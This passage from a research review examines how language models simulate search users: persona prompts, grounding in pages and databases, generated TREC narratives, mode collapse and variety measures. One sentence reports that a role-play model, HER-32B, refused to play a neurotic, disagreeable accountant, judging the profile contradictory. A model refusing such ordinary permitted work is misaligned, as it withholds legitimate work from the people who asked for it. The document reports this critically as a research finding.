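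Alaofi and colleagues attribute the child profile's low score mostly to its instruction that GPT-4 misspell words. The systems do handle misspelled queries badly, which is useful for a developer to know. But the size of the gap depends on how many mistakes GPT-4 made, and nobody compared that number with real children's spelling, so the study can't estimate how much worse search works for children.

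The gains are also doubtful. Five of the six personas scored higher than the original queries in 2022, which is odd if they represent users with different difficulties. One explanation is that GPT-4 tidies up whatever it rewrites. Some of the originals contain slips, such as "breaks in a hurts tenant". Scoring the persona-free variants would have tested this, but Alaofi and colleagues used them only to compare wording.

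### Personas in bulk

Six personas can't represent a market, and several groups now generate them by the million. In *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk (2026) built 1,031,732 buyer personas. They started with about 40 million short descriptions from four public datasets, removed near-copies, and had xAI's model Grok 4.1 Fast expand each remaining one into a full record. A record includes the buyer's name, age, job, goals, frustrations and trusted sources, a search intent label, and usually five queries.

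Here the persona determines the need as well as the wording. Grok wrote each buyer's goals and queries in one go, so there is no fixed need to measure a trait's effect against.

Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk's validation was internal. They checked that every record was complete, measured how evenly the buyers spread across industries and other categories, and tested whether those categories were related. They didn't compare the queries with search logs or the buyers with consumer surveys, and no expert reviewed individual personas. They acknowledge these limits and call whether the queries resemble real ones the central open question.

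The internal checks did reveal some oddities. About 11% of the buyers were under 13, with queries such as "best stacking blocks for 1 year old", so the record combined a child's age with a parent's query. Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk replaced these ages with estimated ones. Three of the 511 industry labels cover 60% of the buyers because the source datasets lean towards education and careers. Buyers in different industries also have different mixes of intent, which the two researchers take as a sign that Grok wrote queries suited to each industry. The variation shows that Grok treats industries differently, but not that the differences are accurate.

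In a small pilot, Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk drew 30 personas of financial technology buyers and sent their 150 queries, five per buyer, to an AI search engine. Two queries from the same buyer shared hardly more words than two from different buyers (an average overlap of 0.042 against 0.041). They concluded that each buyer's queries cover separate needs, rather than rewording a single need as they had assumed. That is plausible, but the figures also mean that the persona had almost no effect on the vocabulary. If a cautious retiree and a startup founder asked in distinctive ways, one would expect more overlap within each buyer's queries.

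### Persona prompts for tracking brands

The corpus has a commercial purpose. Companies want to know whether AI search systems recommend them, and trying to get recommended more often is called generative engine optimization. They measure their visibility by sending the systems a set of prompts at intervals and counting how often their brand appears. Žatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells such measurements and paid for the research.

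The results depend largely on the choice of prompts. In the pilot, the 150 queries produced 751 mentions of 530 brands, and the ten most frequent brands accounted for only 9.3% of the mentions. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, started from keywords that people in Italy had searched for, and found that the AI systems cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The two studies differ in country, industry and method, so comparing them proves little. But detailed queries from simulated buyers could easily make mentions look more widely spread among brands than they are for people who ask short, ordinary questions.

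Several vendors sell persona prompts for this purpose. Semrush presents them as an improvement on prompt lists that companies write by instinct. The newsletter Growth Memo recommends describing each customer segment in five fields and generating 15 to 30 prompts from the description. Scrunch's software reads a brand's website and proposes up to three personas, which reflect the customers the company hopes to attract. Adobe's *Synthetic Personas* describes a product that derives personas from the searches that already bring people to the brand's site. Those searches are better evidence about customers, but they leave out anyone who never finds the site, and the company may most want to learn about those people. The product then generates prompts from each persona and the site's content. Adobe's description doesn't mention checking these prompts against questions customers have asked an AI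 system.

*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* describes a platform that generates prompts without personas. A model writes them from the brand's category, keywords, location and recent market research. A company that could compare both kinds of prompts with its customers' real questions would learn whether personas add anything.

### Structured profiles for search agents

Some simulators search, click and search again, so they need a profile that lasts for a whole session. An early one built on a language model was *BASES* (Ren, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), developed at Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu. Its profiles have eight attributes: age, gender, education, career, wealth, location, personality and interest. The values come from lists that include 2,743 careers, 1,618 interests and 128 personalities. Software draws them at random, following population statistics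 where they exist, and removes contradictions such as a career that doesn't fit the person's age.

GPT-3.5 then plays the user. Its English prompt is to write a short phrase on a topic similar to one of the attributes in the profile, so the queries are rather literal. For a 22-year-old pricing actuary in Barcelona who likes English garden design, the first query is *pricing actuary job opportunities in Barcelona* and the next is *actuarial pricing training courses in Barcelona*. Much of what real people search for is unrelated to anything they would write in a profile.

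Ren and colleagues report that the simulated users behave much like real ones. They compared GPT-3.5's queries with those of people doing assigned search tasks. In the first query, 90.8% of the subject words matched, and in rewritten queries, 82.5% did. GPT-4 judged 99% of the first queries consistent with the human ones. The simulated users clicked the same result as the human 51% of the time.

However, the test provides little evidence about the eight attributes, because for this comparison Ren and colleagues had ChatGPT write the profiles from descriptions of the tasks the people were working on. A simulator whose profile already describes the task will use the task's words, whatever age or personality the profile specifies.

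To show that the attributes matter, Ren and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical profiles. In one pair, both profiles describe a 64-year-old performance poet in Delhi who likes cooking, and only the personality differs. The "amiable" poet searches for recipes, and the "sociable" poet searches for cooking clubs, classes and festivals. GPT-3.5 may have responded to the word "sociable", or the difference may be due to chance, since language models can produce different output when run twice on the same prompt. Ren and colleagues take different behaviour from similar users as evidence of personalisation, but a simulator that chose its topics at random would pass this test too. Running each profile several times would show how much of the difference is noise.

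BASES produced useful training data. A ranking model trained on 1,000 simulated Chinese sessions scored an nDCG of 0.36 for the top result on real Baidu sessions, against 0.23 for the same model trained on 143,155 older real sessions. This is evidence for the simulated sessions as a whole, including their fresh Google results, but not for any particular trait.

Later profiles separate who the user is from how they phrase requests. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from PayPal, describes a set of personality traits and a separate four-level setting for how direct or vague the user is. Across 64,698 simulated conversations, the share in which the AI agent achieved the user's goal varied by 15.8 percentage points between personas. The traits affect the simulation, but this result doesn't show whether real people with those traits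 would cause the same difficulties.

### Traits inferred from observed people

The remaining approach is to derive personas from people's observed search behaviour. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* cites work by Mansour and colleagues, who built shopping personas from clicks, purchases and prices. A model using these personas matched the behaviour of the whole population more closely than a model without them.

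The most careful study of search queries is *Understanding and Modeling Heterogeneous Search Behavior*, by Abu Onq, Ma and colleagues (2026). They recruited 64 people, eight in each of eight groups that combined age (18–42 or over 50), gender, and whether the person spoke only English or other languages too. Everyone did the same six tasks, such as finding a chicken soup recipe, assessing wind power and recycling a car battery. Each task was described in a backstory, shown as an image so that nobody could copy the text. Participants wrote their first query in a plain form with no autocomplete suggestions, then searched on Google, and afterwards explained their choices in an interview. This gave 384 first queries, and the researchers knew the task and the participant behind each one.

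Age was the most consistent predictor of the three traits. Older participants wrote longer queries, with more punctuation and more new words (words that weren't in the backstory). They also spent longer reading the results page, while younger participants clicked more. In the interviews, older people described deciding on their criteria before typing, while younger ones more often left the interpretation to the search engine ("Google usually guesses what you need"). Men wrote longer queries than women and used more new words. People who spoke only English used slightly more punctuation and new words, and multilingual people asked more questions.

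Some of these effects may be due to chance. Each participant contributed six queries, so the 384 queries are not independent, and a few wordy people could make a group of 32 look wordy. Abu Onq and colleagues also tested 28 measures against three traits, and about four of those 84 tests would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level. They leave both problems to future work. The effects of age and gender on query length pass a stricter 1% level, but most of the effects of language on wording pass only the 5% level.

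Abu Onq and colleagues then tried to reproduce each person's queries with a language model, using a loop:

1. A model reads what is known about a person: age, gender and language, extracts from the interview, and logs of clicks, reading times and use of suggestions.
2. It scores the person from 0 to 1 on six traits, such as willingness to make an effort, reliance on the system's suggestions, and preference for authoritative sources. Every score must point to evidence.
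3. A simulator gets this profile and a backstory, and writes as many queries as the person did. It has no access to the web.
4. Software compares the simulated queries with the real ones.
5. Another model reads both sets, identifies traits that the profile exaggerates or neglects, and proposes changes. The loop repeats until the queries are similar enough or stop improving.

The profile comes from some of a person's tasks, and the comparison uses the others. The table shows how results vary with the information in the profile. Similarity measures how close the simulated queries are in meaning to the real ones, and higher is better. Divergence measures how much real and simulated queries differ in the kinds of new words they add to the backstory, such as abbreviations or extra constraints, and lower is better.

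| Information about the person | Similarity | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Age, gender and language | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Interview | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Interview plus age, gender and language | 0.68 | 0.31 |

The profiles beat the simple baselines by a wide margin, and a demographic sketch gets less than halfway to the best result. But the baseline score of 0.11 is hard to believe, because the simulator still had the backstory, and two queries about chicken soup recipes should be fairly similar in meaning no matter who wrote them. On backstories from the same collection, GPT-3.5 with no persona matched at least a tenth of human queries word for word. If the baseline scored low for some reason other than the missing profile, the table overstates what the profiles contribute.

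The interview extracts may also have hinted at queries that the simulator was supposed to predict, because interviewers spoke to participants after all six tasks and asked them why they had used particular words. The loop blocks verbatim copying, but Abu Onq and colleagues accept that leakage remains possible and suggest masking the relevant passages. The loop can also stop once similarity on the held-out tasks is high enough, which tends to inflate the final score. A harder test would be to give the simulator another participant's profile and measure how far the similarity falls.

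Even if the gain is real, few developers could use it, because a developer who can interview users for an hour about their searches already has real queries to test with.

### Which traits have evidence behind them

The evidence that a trait changes queries is strongest for device, expertise and childhood. Research reviewed by Alaofi and colleagues found that people type shorter queries on phones than on computers, and that spoken queries are longer and closer to ordinary speech. In a 2009 study by White and colleagues, experts wrote longer queries than novices and were 50% more likely to use technical terms. Children write long, question-like queries and make spelling mistakes. GPT-4's simulated queries mostly differed in the same ways, but the profiles it was given drew on the same research, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The phone finding dates from 2007, before touchscreens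 were common.

Age affects queries, but researchers disagree about how. A 2017 study by Sanchiz and colleagues found that older adults added fewer new keywords than younger ones, while Abu Onq and colleagues found that they added more. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Telling a model to write as a 70-year-old therefore doesn't specify which pattern its queries should follow.

There is less evidence on gender and language. All the multilingual participants in the 2026 study were proficient in English, so it can't support personas who struggle with English. The evidence for those personas comes from a small 2015 study by Chu and colleagues, in which Chinese and Hungarian speakers searching in English fell back on short, simple keywords.

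It is still mostly an assumption that personality, wealth, career and the shopping habits in BloomIntent influence how people word their queries. Career and location must affect what people search for, since actuaries look up actuarial exams more often than other people do, but none of these studies measured how often. Personality instructions can make a model's wording more varied, but in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, a 2026 test on e-commerce search, the instructions that consistently brought queries closer to real traffic were about syntax. Four of the six traits that Abu Onq and colleagues inferred are associated with query length, but they inferred the traits partly from the logs that contain those queries.

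Monaco and colleagues used a design that could test such traits one at a time. They wrote three-sentence buyer personas covering life stage, experience with the product and attitude to price, and made variants in which only the price sentence changed. They placed the personas before fixed questions to see how AI search systems responded, and ran every combination ten times. The same design would work for a query simulator. If changing the price sentence alters the queries no more than rerunning the same persona does, the trait has no measurable effect on them.

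In the study of 64 people, the task affected the queries more consistently than any trait did. Complex tasks and long backstories led to longer queries with more new words, regardless of who was searching. A developer with a limited budget would probably get more realistic variety by writing many detailed needs than by attaching many biographies to a few needs.

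## Grounding queries in web pages, databases and real sessions

A language model that invents a persona's detailed needs from memory gets some of them wrong. A model whose training ended before August 2023 might have a couple search for honeymoon hotels in Lahaina, a town on Maui that a wildfire largely destroyed that month. Basing the queries on outside material, which researchers call grounding, can prevent such errors. The material covers events after the model's training, supplies the right names for hotels and brands, and limits the queries to things that exist.

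A drawback of grounding is that real searchers haven't read the material. Some couples will look for hotels in Lahaina because they never heard about the fire, but a simulator grounded in news about the fire won't generate that query.

### Web pages

The usual way to ground queries in web pages is to send a query to a search engine, have a model summarise the top results and put the summary into the prompt. BloomIntent does this with results from Google and Naver. The summary can distort the simulated queries.

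One is that the model borrows the pages' wording. Suppose a couple wants a quiet place to stay on Maui where they can snorkel from the beach, and a search engine has two pages to choose from:

- Page A: "Adults-only oceanfront resort on Maui with direct reef access"
- Page B: "Quiet Maui hotel near the airport"

Only page A meets the need. A model that knows nothing except the couple's wishes might write *quiet Maui hotel near snorkelling*. A model that has read page A might write *adults-only Maui resort reef access*. A crude search engine could score each page by how many of the query's five words it contains:

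| Query | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Without context: *quiet Maui hotel near snorkelling* | 1 | 4 |
| With context: *adults-only Maui resort reef access* | 5 | 1 |

The engine fails on the first query and succeeds on the second, although both express the same need. To succeed on the first, it would have to work out that people snorkel at reefs and that a resort without children is probably quiet, an ability the second query doesn't test.

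For *FormBench*, Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write questions from passages in chemical patents, and counted the source passage as the correct answer to each question. The word-matching system BM25 scored an nDCG of 0.375, and only a model they had trained on the same kind of question did better. Commercial models from OpenAI and Voyage, which match meanings, scored 0.009 at most. Venugopal and colleagues are not surprised by BM25's score, since questions written from a passage can be expected to share its words. Shared words only partly explain the gap, though. The other passages being searched came from the same field of chemistry, which made them hard to tell apart. When passages from random patents replaced them, OpenAI's larger model rose to 0.213 and BM25 to 0.467.

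Queries generated from a summary of ten search results should borrow less wording than queries generated from a single passage, because the summary is further from the answer. Borrowing is mainly a problem in first queries, since someone who has already read a few pages about Maui may well type "reef access" in a third or fourth query.

The other distortion arises when the context comes from the engine under test. Suppose the engine has no useful page about nut allergies in Hawaiian hotels. Its results for *Hawaii honeymoon* are about packages and beaches, so the summary of them doesn't mention allergies, and a model that has to stay close to the summary writes queries about packages and beaches. The engine does well on these, and no query tests whether it can help the couple with the allergy.

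A search engine also favours some pages over others. *PolQA* (2022) pairs Polish questions with matching passages. For passages that people found by searching freely, 35.6% of the words in a question also appeared in its passage, compared with 51.5% for passages proposed by a word-matching search engine. A simulator that gets its context from such an engine will get fewer pages that discuss the subject in other words.

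Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found that questions generated from documents can miss kinds of questions that users often ask. They tested a chatbot that answers students' questions from the web pages and documents of a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the chatbot's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions that they had recently needed answered. Two annotators found no page that would answer 157 of the students' questions (49%), because these depended on live data or the student's own circumstances, or were too vague to match a single document. Every generated question had a page because it was written from one. A test made only of generated questions therefore can't show how the chatbot responds when it should say that it doesn't know.

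The generated questions missed some student needs even though the chatbot had the right page. The academic calendar answered a quarter of the student questions that had a matching page, yet Gemini Notebook wrote no questions in the calendar category. Its questions covered 165 documents, while the students needed only 53, and they were about thesis procedures five times as often as the students' questions were. Generating more questions wouldn't have helped, because a random sample of 165 of the 1,851 questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set. Kucia and Gawlik used the default settings and no personas, so a prompt that described hurried students might have done better. The chatbot also found the right page far less often for the students' questions than for the generated ones.

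Some precautions are easy to take. A developer can take context from a different engine, or pass on names, prices and dates without the sentences around them. Writing some of the needs before retrieving anything would also help keep the allergic couple in the test. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test for AI assistants, restricts its simulated user for a similar reason. The simulated user has no access to the underlying preferences that the assistant must respect, because leaking them would make the task too easy.

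### A database of cities

A database contains few ready-made sentences to borrow, and it can also supply the correct answers. Banerjee, Satish and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTRIPs*, used one to write queries for systems that recommend city trips:

1. They took about 197,000 English character sketches from PersonaHub, a public collection of machine-written personas, grouped them by topic and kept the most typical one from each group. This left 200.
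2. They built a database of 200 European cities with their costs, sights, air quality, walkability and monthly visitor numbers. A city's popularity depends on its number of Tripadvisor reviews.
3. They combined each persona with filters, such as a low budget, a trip in February or an interest in nightlife. Some combinations also included a sustainability condition, such as clean air.
4. They looked up the cities that met the filters, and discarded the combination if there were none. Of 2,400 combinations, 2,302 remained.
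5. A model, either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.2 90B, received the persona, the filters and the facts about the matching cities, and wrote the traveller's request.

Step 4 ensures that every request has an answer, so the method leaves out requests for a combination that no city offers. Real travellers sometimes make such requests, and a good recommender should tell them that no city fits.

Each model wrote every request without the persona, with it, and with both the persona and an example query. GPT-4o checked whether the filters appeared in the query and whether the persona would have phrased it that way. Two experts made the same checks on 60 examples from each model. The table shows the results for Gemini, and Llama's were similar. Variety measures how little the queries repeat one another's wording, and higher is better.

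| | No persona | Persona | Persona and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters found in the query (GPT-4o) | 72% | 60% | 4% |
| Queries that fully reflect the filters (experts) | 87% | 84% | 34% |
| Queries that fit the persona (GPT-4o) | – | 33% | 60% |
| Queries that fit the persona (experts) | – | 39% | 51% |
| Variety | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Adding the persona made the queries much more varied, and experts judged them only slightly less accurate. Adding the example made them much less accurate. In one case, the persona was a trader who sells artisans' work around the world, and the filters were nightlife and a little-known city. With the example in the prompt, Gemini wrote a query for cities with "rich cultural heritage, historic centers, and local artisan markets", which suits the trader but omits both filters. Banerjee and colleagues think the models followed the persona and the example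 too closely.

The experts and GPT-4o disagree sharply about this last version. The experts found that a third of the queries reflected all their filters, so the average share of filters reflected in a query should be at least a third, but GPT-4o put it at 4%. Either the 60 examples were unusually good or one of the judges was badly wrong. The experts also disagreed with each other more about personas than about filters, which is understandable, since it is unclear exactly how a persona such as a wandering trader would write.

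Database fields can leave traces in a query's wording, just as web pages do. One query generated without a persona asks for "European cities with low popularity for a nightlife-focused trip". Few travellers would say "low popularity", which is the name of a filter. No travellers wrote queries for comparison. Banerjee and colleagues considered having people write them, but decided that qualified writers would be too hard to find.

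The database was most useful for revealing that Gemini favours popular cities. Banerjee and colleagues asked Gemini, now with web search, to recommend cities from the list of 200 for each query. About 59% of the cities in the database are highly popular, but 79% of Gemini's recommendations were. The figure was still 77% when the query asked for a little-known place. Asked for a less-visited city with historical sites and museums, Gemini suggested Budapest and Prague, while the matching cities in the database included Kars in Türkiye and Ioannina in Greece. The stilted wording of some queries hardly weakens this finding, because the request for somewhere quiet was clear. But Banerjee and colleagues chose the filters to give little-known and famous cities equal shares, so we can't tell from this set how many travellers would be affected.

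### Long requests from clusters of short queries

Neither web pages nor databases record what people want to know. Query logs do, and the organisers of a 2025 TREC contest tried to turn short queries into the kind of long request that someone might make to an AI search system. In this contest, the retrieval augmented generation (RAG) track, systems find passages and write answers that cite them. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, explain that such requests were not readily available and that having people write them would have been cumbersome. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries*, describe what they did instead:

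1. They collected short queries from earlier TREC contests and from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset built from questions that people had asked the search engine Bing.
2. An algorithm grouped queries with similar meanings, with at least four in each group.
3. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each treated a group as one person's search session and wrote a request of two or three sentences, which TREC calls a narrative.
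4. Each model rewrote the other's narrative, and a person chose the best of the four versions.

The 105 resulting narratives became the contest's test set. They are based on real questions, but the sessions are invented. In a real session, such as Ted's move from "grand prix" to "grand prix attack", one person's queries serve one purpose. Here an algorithm grouped the queries, and the prompt told the models that a single user had typed them all. One group includes a question about the meaning of "community" in science, another about promoting nation-building in a community, and a third about what a grassroots organisation is. The narrative begins "I want a thorough understanding of what makes up a community" and goes on to ask about all three, though it is hard to imagine one person needing them at once. The prompt also suggested adding a topic that wasn't in the group. Some of the short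 queries may not have been real either. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the 2023 contest, from which Upadhyay and colleagues drew, also included queries written by language models.

Upadhyay and colleagues compared 25 of the narratives with 25 of the short queries from the 2024 contest, and with 25 narratives that people wrote for a TREC contest in 2006:

| Average | 2024 queries | 2025 narratives | Human narratives, 2006 |
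|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1.00 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| Words per sentence | 8.6 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| Concepts per sentence | 3.2 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Connectors (such as "and") per sentence | 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.7 | 14.6 | 13.3 |

A 2025 narrative is about 46 words long, compared with 9 for a 2024 query. Its sentences resemble the human-written ones from 2006 in most respects but have twice as many connectors, probably because the models had to join unrelated questions.

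The longer requests seem harder to answer, but the evidence is mixed. Between 2024 and 2025, the nDCG of a system that matches text by meaning fell from 0.60 to 0.53, while BM25's score rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36. Upadhyay and colleagues also report a large fall in recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the top ten. Some of that fall is expected, because a request with many parts has more relevant passages and the top ten can still hold only ten.

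The grading also affects what the contest measures. Organisers split each narrative into parts, and human assessors graded a passage by how many parts it answered. One part earned a 2, and four or more earned the top grade, 4. For a narrative about sport and society, a passage listing the topics of a sports history course received a 4, while a thorough article on athletes' pay alone would get a 2. Assessors chose which narratives to work on and had time to judge the retrieval results for only 22 of the 105.

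Upadhyay and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the generated narratives from human ones. Three annotators saw 25 human narratives from 2006 and 25 generated ones. They took 19 of the human narratives for human but only 11 (44%) of the generated ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), but with only 50 narratives that doesn't show the two kinds are indistinguishable, as Upadhyay and colleagues suggest they are. The annotators also didn't see the requests in the form used in the contest, because GPT-5 had first rewritten them in the style of the 2006 narratives, which begin with phrases like "The analyst is interested in".

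None of this establishes that people send such requests to search systems. The 2006 narratives were written for a contest, on behalf of an imaginary analyst. For their claim that users now write detailed questions, Upadhyay and colleagues cite a 2017 study of spoken search and a 2023 overview of conversational search, and neither can show how people use today's AI search. *Search Arena* provides better evidence that people have needs of this kind, since it found real prompts that asked for a summary of several sources or a reasoned judgement based on them. But a person with a complicated need may type a short question, read the answer and then ask for more. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that real users' messages in a TREC contest on conversational assistants averaged 12.8 words, about a quarter of the length of a 2025 narrative.

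### Whether grounding makes queries more realistic

A direct test of grounding would run the same simulator with and without the outside material and compare both sets of queries with what people typed. No published study of these methods appears to have done this. BloomIntent's baseline had no web context, but it also differed in other ways. Banerjee and colleagues checked their grounding by searching the database with each finished query and measuring how closely the results matched the facts in the original prompt. The similarity was 0.41 to 0.48, compared with 0.07 for a paragraph of Lorem Ipsum filler text. Any sentence about European cities would probably score higher than Lorem Ipsum, so the comparison also needed queries that a model had written without the database.

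The closest experiment is in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 backstories for which crowd workers had already written first queries without seeing any search results. Eight language models then wrote queries from the same backstories with five prompts. Three prompts gave only the backstory: a plain one, one that asked the model to write as an expert, and one that told it to avoid concepts the backstory didn't support. The other two added either excerpts or key terms from relevant documents.

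Ma and colleagues looked for words that a searcher would be unlikely to know yet. They flagged a concept if it was prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the backstory and from every crowd worker's query. In one backstory, a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for *mad cow disease symptoms in humans*, but a model wrote *NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob*, which contains much of what the searcher was trying to find out.

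Excluding generic words, flagged concepts made up 7.4% of all concepts in the models' queries, and they appeared for 97 of the 100 backstories. No prompt eliminated them, not even those that gave the model no documents. A model has read about prion diseases in training, so it can still draw on that knowledge without the web context. Filtering worked better than prompting. Ma and colleagues removed 99% of the problem by selecting among finished queries based on where their concepts came from.

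The 7.4% is probably too high. Human checkers confirmed only about two thirds of the flagged concepts they examined, even by a lenient standard. The method would also flag "prion disease" if a doctor typed it without having read any results and no crowd worker had used the term.

Deleting a flagged concept from a query changed the search results more than deleting a random one did, but the flagged concepts explained less than 2% of the variation in evaluation results. Borrowing is probably a bigger problem in tests like Venugopal and colleagues', where Claude wrote the patent questions from the passages that the systems had to find, whereas most of Ma and colleagues' prompts contained no documents. A developer should therefore worry more about keeping the correct answer out of the prompt than about removing every expert term.

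Ma and colleagues gave the models fixed backstories, so their experiment couldn't detect whether simulated queries leave out some of the needs real users have. To test for that, a researcher would have to let the simulator choose the needs as well as write the queries, once with the engine's own pages and once without, and count how many real needs each version missed. Kucia and Gawlik already have the students' questions to compare against, but they ran only the version with the documents.

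## Too little variety and too much stereotype

Even with good source material, a simulator can miss real needs because its simulated users may be too alike. Language models tend to return a few typical outputs when someone wants many different ones, which researchers call mode collapse. They can also stereotype, making members of a group more alike, and groups more different from one another, than they are in reality. The two failures can offset each other in an overall measure of variety, but one formula separates them.

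### One formula for both failures

Statisticians split the variation in a population into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the group averages

For a yes-or-no feature of a query, such as whether it mentions price, the variance within a group is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of the group's queries that have the feature. The variance is zero when all or none of the queries have it and largest when half do. In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of retirees and students are planning honeymoons, and 30% of the retirees' real queries and 40% of the students' mention price. A simulator that treats retirees as rich and students as poor produces 5% and 95% instead.

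| | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Retirees' queries that mention price | 30% | 5% |
| Students' queries that mention price | 40% | 95% |
| Variance within groups | (0.21 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.225 | (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 2 = 0.0475 |
| Variance between groups | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.45² = 0.2025 |
| Total | 0.2275 | 0.25 |

(The real groups each lie 5 percentage points from the overall average of 35%, and the simulated groups lie 45 points from theirs, which is 50%.)

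Mode collapse shrinks the variation within groups, and stereotyping inflates the variation between them. Here the total variation is slightly higher for the simulated queries than for the real ones, so a developer who measured only the total would find nothing wrong. R², the share of the total that lies between groups, is more useful. It is 1% for the real queries and 81% for the simulated ones.

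Collapse can also happen without stereotyping. If 2% of each group's simulated queries mentioned price, the variance within groups would be only 0.02 and the variance between them would be zero. The formula measures only spread, so neither term reflects that the simulator in the table mentions price too often overall.

### Why the same answer keeps coming back

A group's simulated queries can vary between personas or between runs of the same persona. Variation between runs is surprisingly weak. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of the calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of the calls. They also told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A all 200 times.

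Each call is a separate conversation with no record of the others, so a model that gives its single best answer will give the same one again. A developer who runs the student persona 100 times, hoping that about 40 of the queries will mention price, needs the model to vary its answers across calls in that proportion, which GPT-4o could not do here. Adding personas did not fix the problem. Jang and colleagues paired opinion-survey questions with personas and ran each of 100 pairs 50 times. For 57% of the pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

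Much of the problem comes from how developers turn a language model into an assistant. They start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, mostly from the web. They then train it on example answers and on people's choices between answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these choices favour typical text because people like what is familiar. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the raters tended to judge the more predictable answer more helpful.

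They also worked out what such a preference does to a model. Among answers that are equally good, the trained model's probability for each one is proportional to the base model's probability raised to the power γ:

γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text, and β is how firmly the training holds the model to the base model's behaviour. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Suppose that a base model would write *Hawaii honeymoon packages* 50% of the time, *Hawaii honeymoon reviews* 30% and *Hawaii honeymoon weather* 20%, and that γ is 3:

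- Packages: 0.5³ = 0.125, or 78% of the new total
- Reviews: 0.3³ = 0.027, or 17%
- Weather: 0.2³ = 0.008, or 5%

The most common query crowds out the others, although nobody thought it better.

Preference training can't be the only cause. Mistral 7B went through no preference stage, according to its developer's public description, and Jang and colleagues still found it much worse than its base model at following a stated distribution. They also tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The share of probability in the wrong place, their measure of error, rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a last stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that also found preference training harmful, because it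 reduced variety, but found that example answers preserved variety. The same paper cites a case in which examples did reduce variety. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

Prompts can narrow the output further. Alaofi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for searches that someone with a given profile would be *likely* to write, and BloomIntent filters out goals that seem implausible. Both instructions are sensible, but the most likely query for a retired nurse is by definition the typical one. A model's plausibility judgments can also exclude real people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that HER-32B, a role-play model, refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant because the profile seemed contradictory. If a model like that filtered personas for plausibility,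 the test would leave out some ordinary accountants.

### Three measures of variety and what they miss

Three common measures give a number for how varied a set of queries is. Consider two small sets:

- Set A: *Hawaii honeymoon packages*, *Hawaii honeymoon reviews*, *Hawaii honeymoon weather*
- Set B: *cheap Hawaii honeymoon packages*, *low-cost Maui newlywed deals*, *budget romantic island holiday*

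Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences. Set A has six sequences, but "Hawaii honeymoon" occurs three times, so only four are different and the score is 0.67. Set B scores 1 because no pair of words repeats, even though everyone in it wants a cheap trip and the people in set A want three different things. Distinct-2 also tends to fall as a set grows, because common word pairs repeat, so scores are comparable only between sets of similar size.

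Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many of a translation's sequences of one to four words also appear in a reference translation. Self-BLEU scores each query as if it were the translation and all the others were references, then averages the scores, so a lower number means more variety. Like Distinct-2, it doesn't account for meaning. It also suits long texts better than searches, because a three-word query contains no four-word sequences, and its score then depends on how the software handles their absence.

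Mean pairwise similarity, which Choi and colleagues used on BloomIntent's intents, averages how close in meaning each pair of queries is. It would correctly show that the queries in set B are close in meaning, but it doesn't show whether queries fall into groups. Suppose that two thoroughly stereotyped groups each produce 50 identical queries, one group requesting packages and the other reviews, and that a package query has a similarity of 0.2 to a review query. The mean is 0.60. A set of 100 different queries, each with a similarity of 0.6 to every other, has the same mean.

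None of the three measures involves real people, so none shows how much variety is right. Zhang and colleagues give some idea for conversation. In real dialogues where one person urged another to give to charity, the person being urged had an average Distinct-2 score of 0.81, so a simulator that scored 1 would be more varied than the real people were on average.

### Personas that differ only on paper

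Xiao and colleagues built a better set of measures, which compare a whole simulated population with a real one. They made 1,144 personas by combining 26 attributes, including age, country, job, income, politics, hobbies and personality. Eight models played every persona in a 44-question personality test, a set of 131 moral dilemmas and a written self-introduction. For the personality test, Xiao and colleagues also had answers from 2,058 people in the United States. They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and measured three things:

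- Coverage: draw a sphere around each real person, just large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated person.
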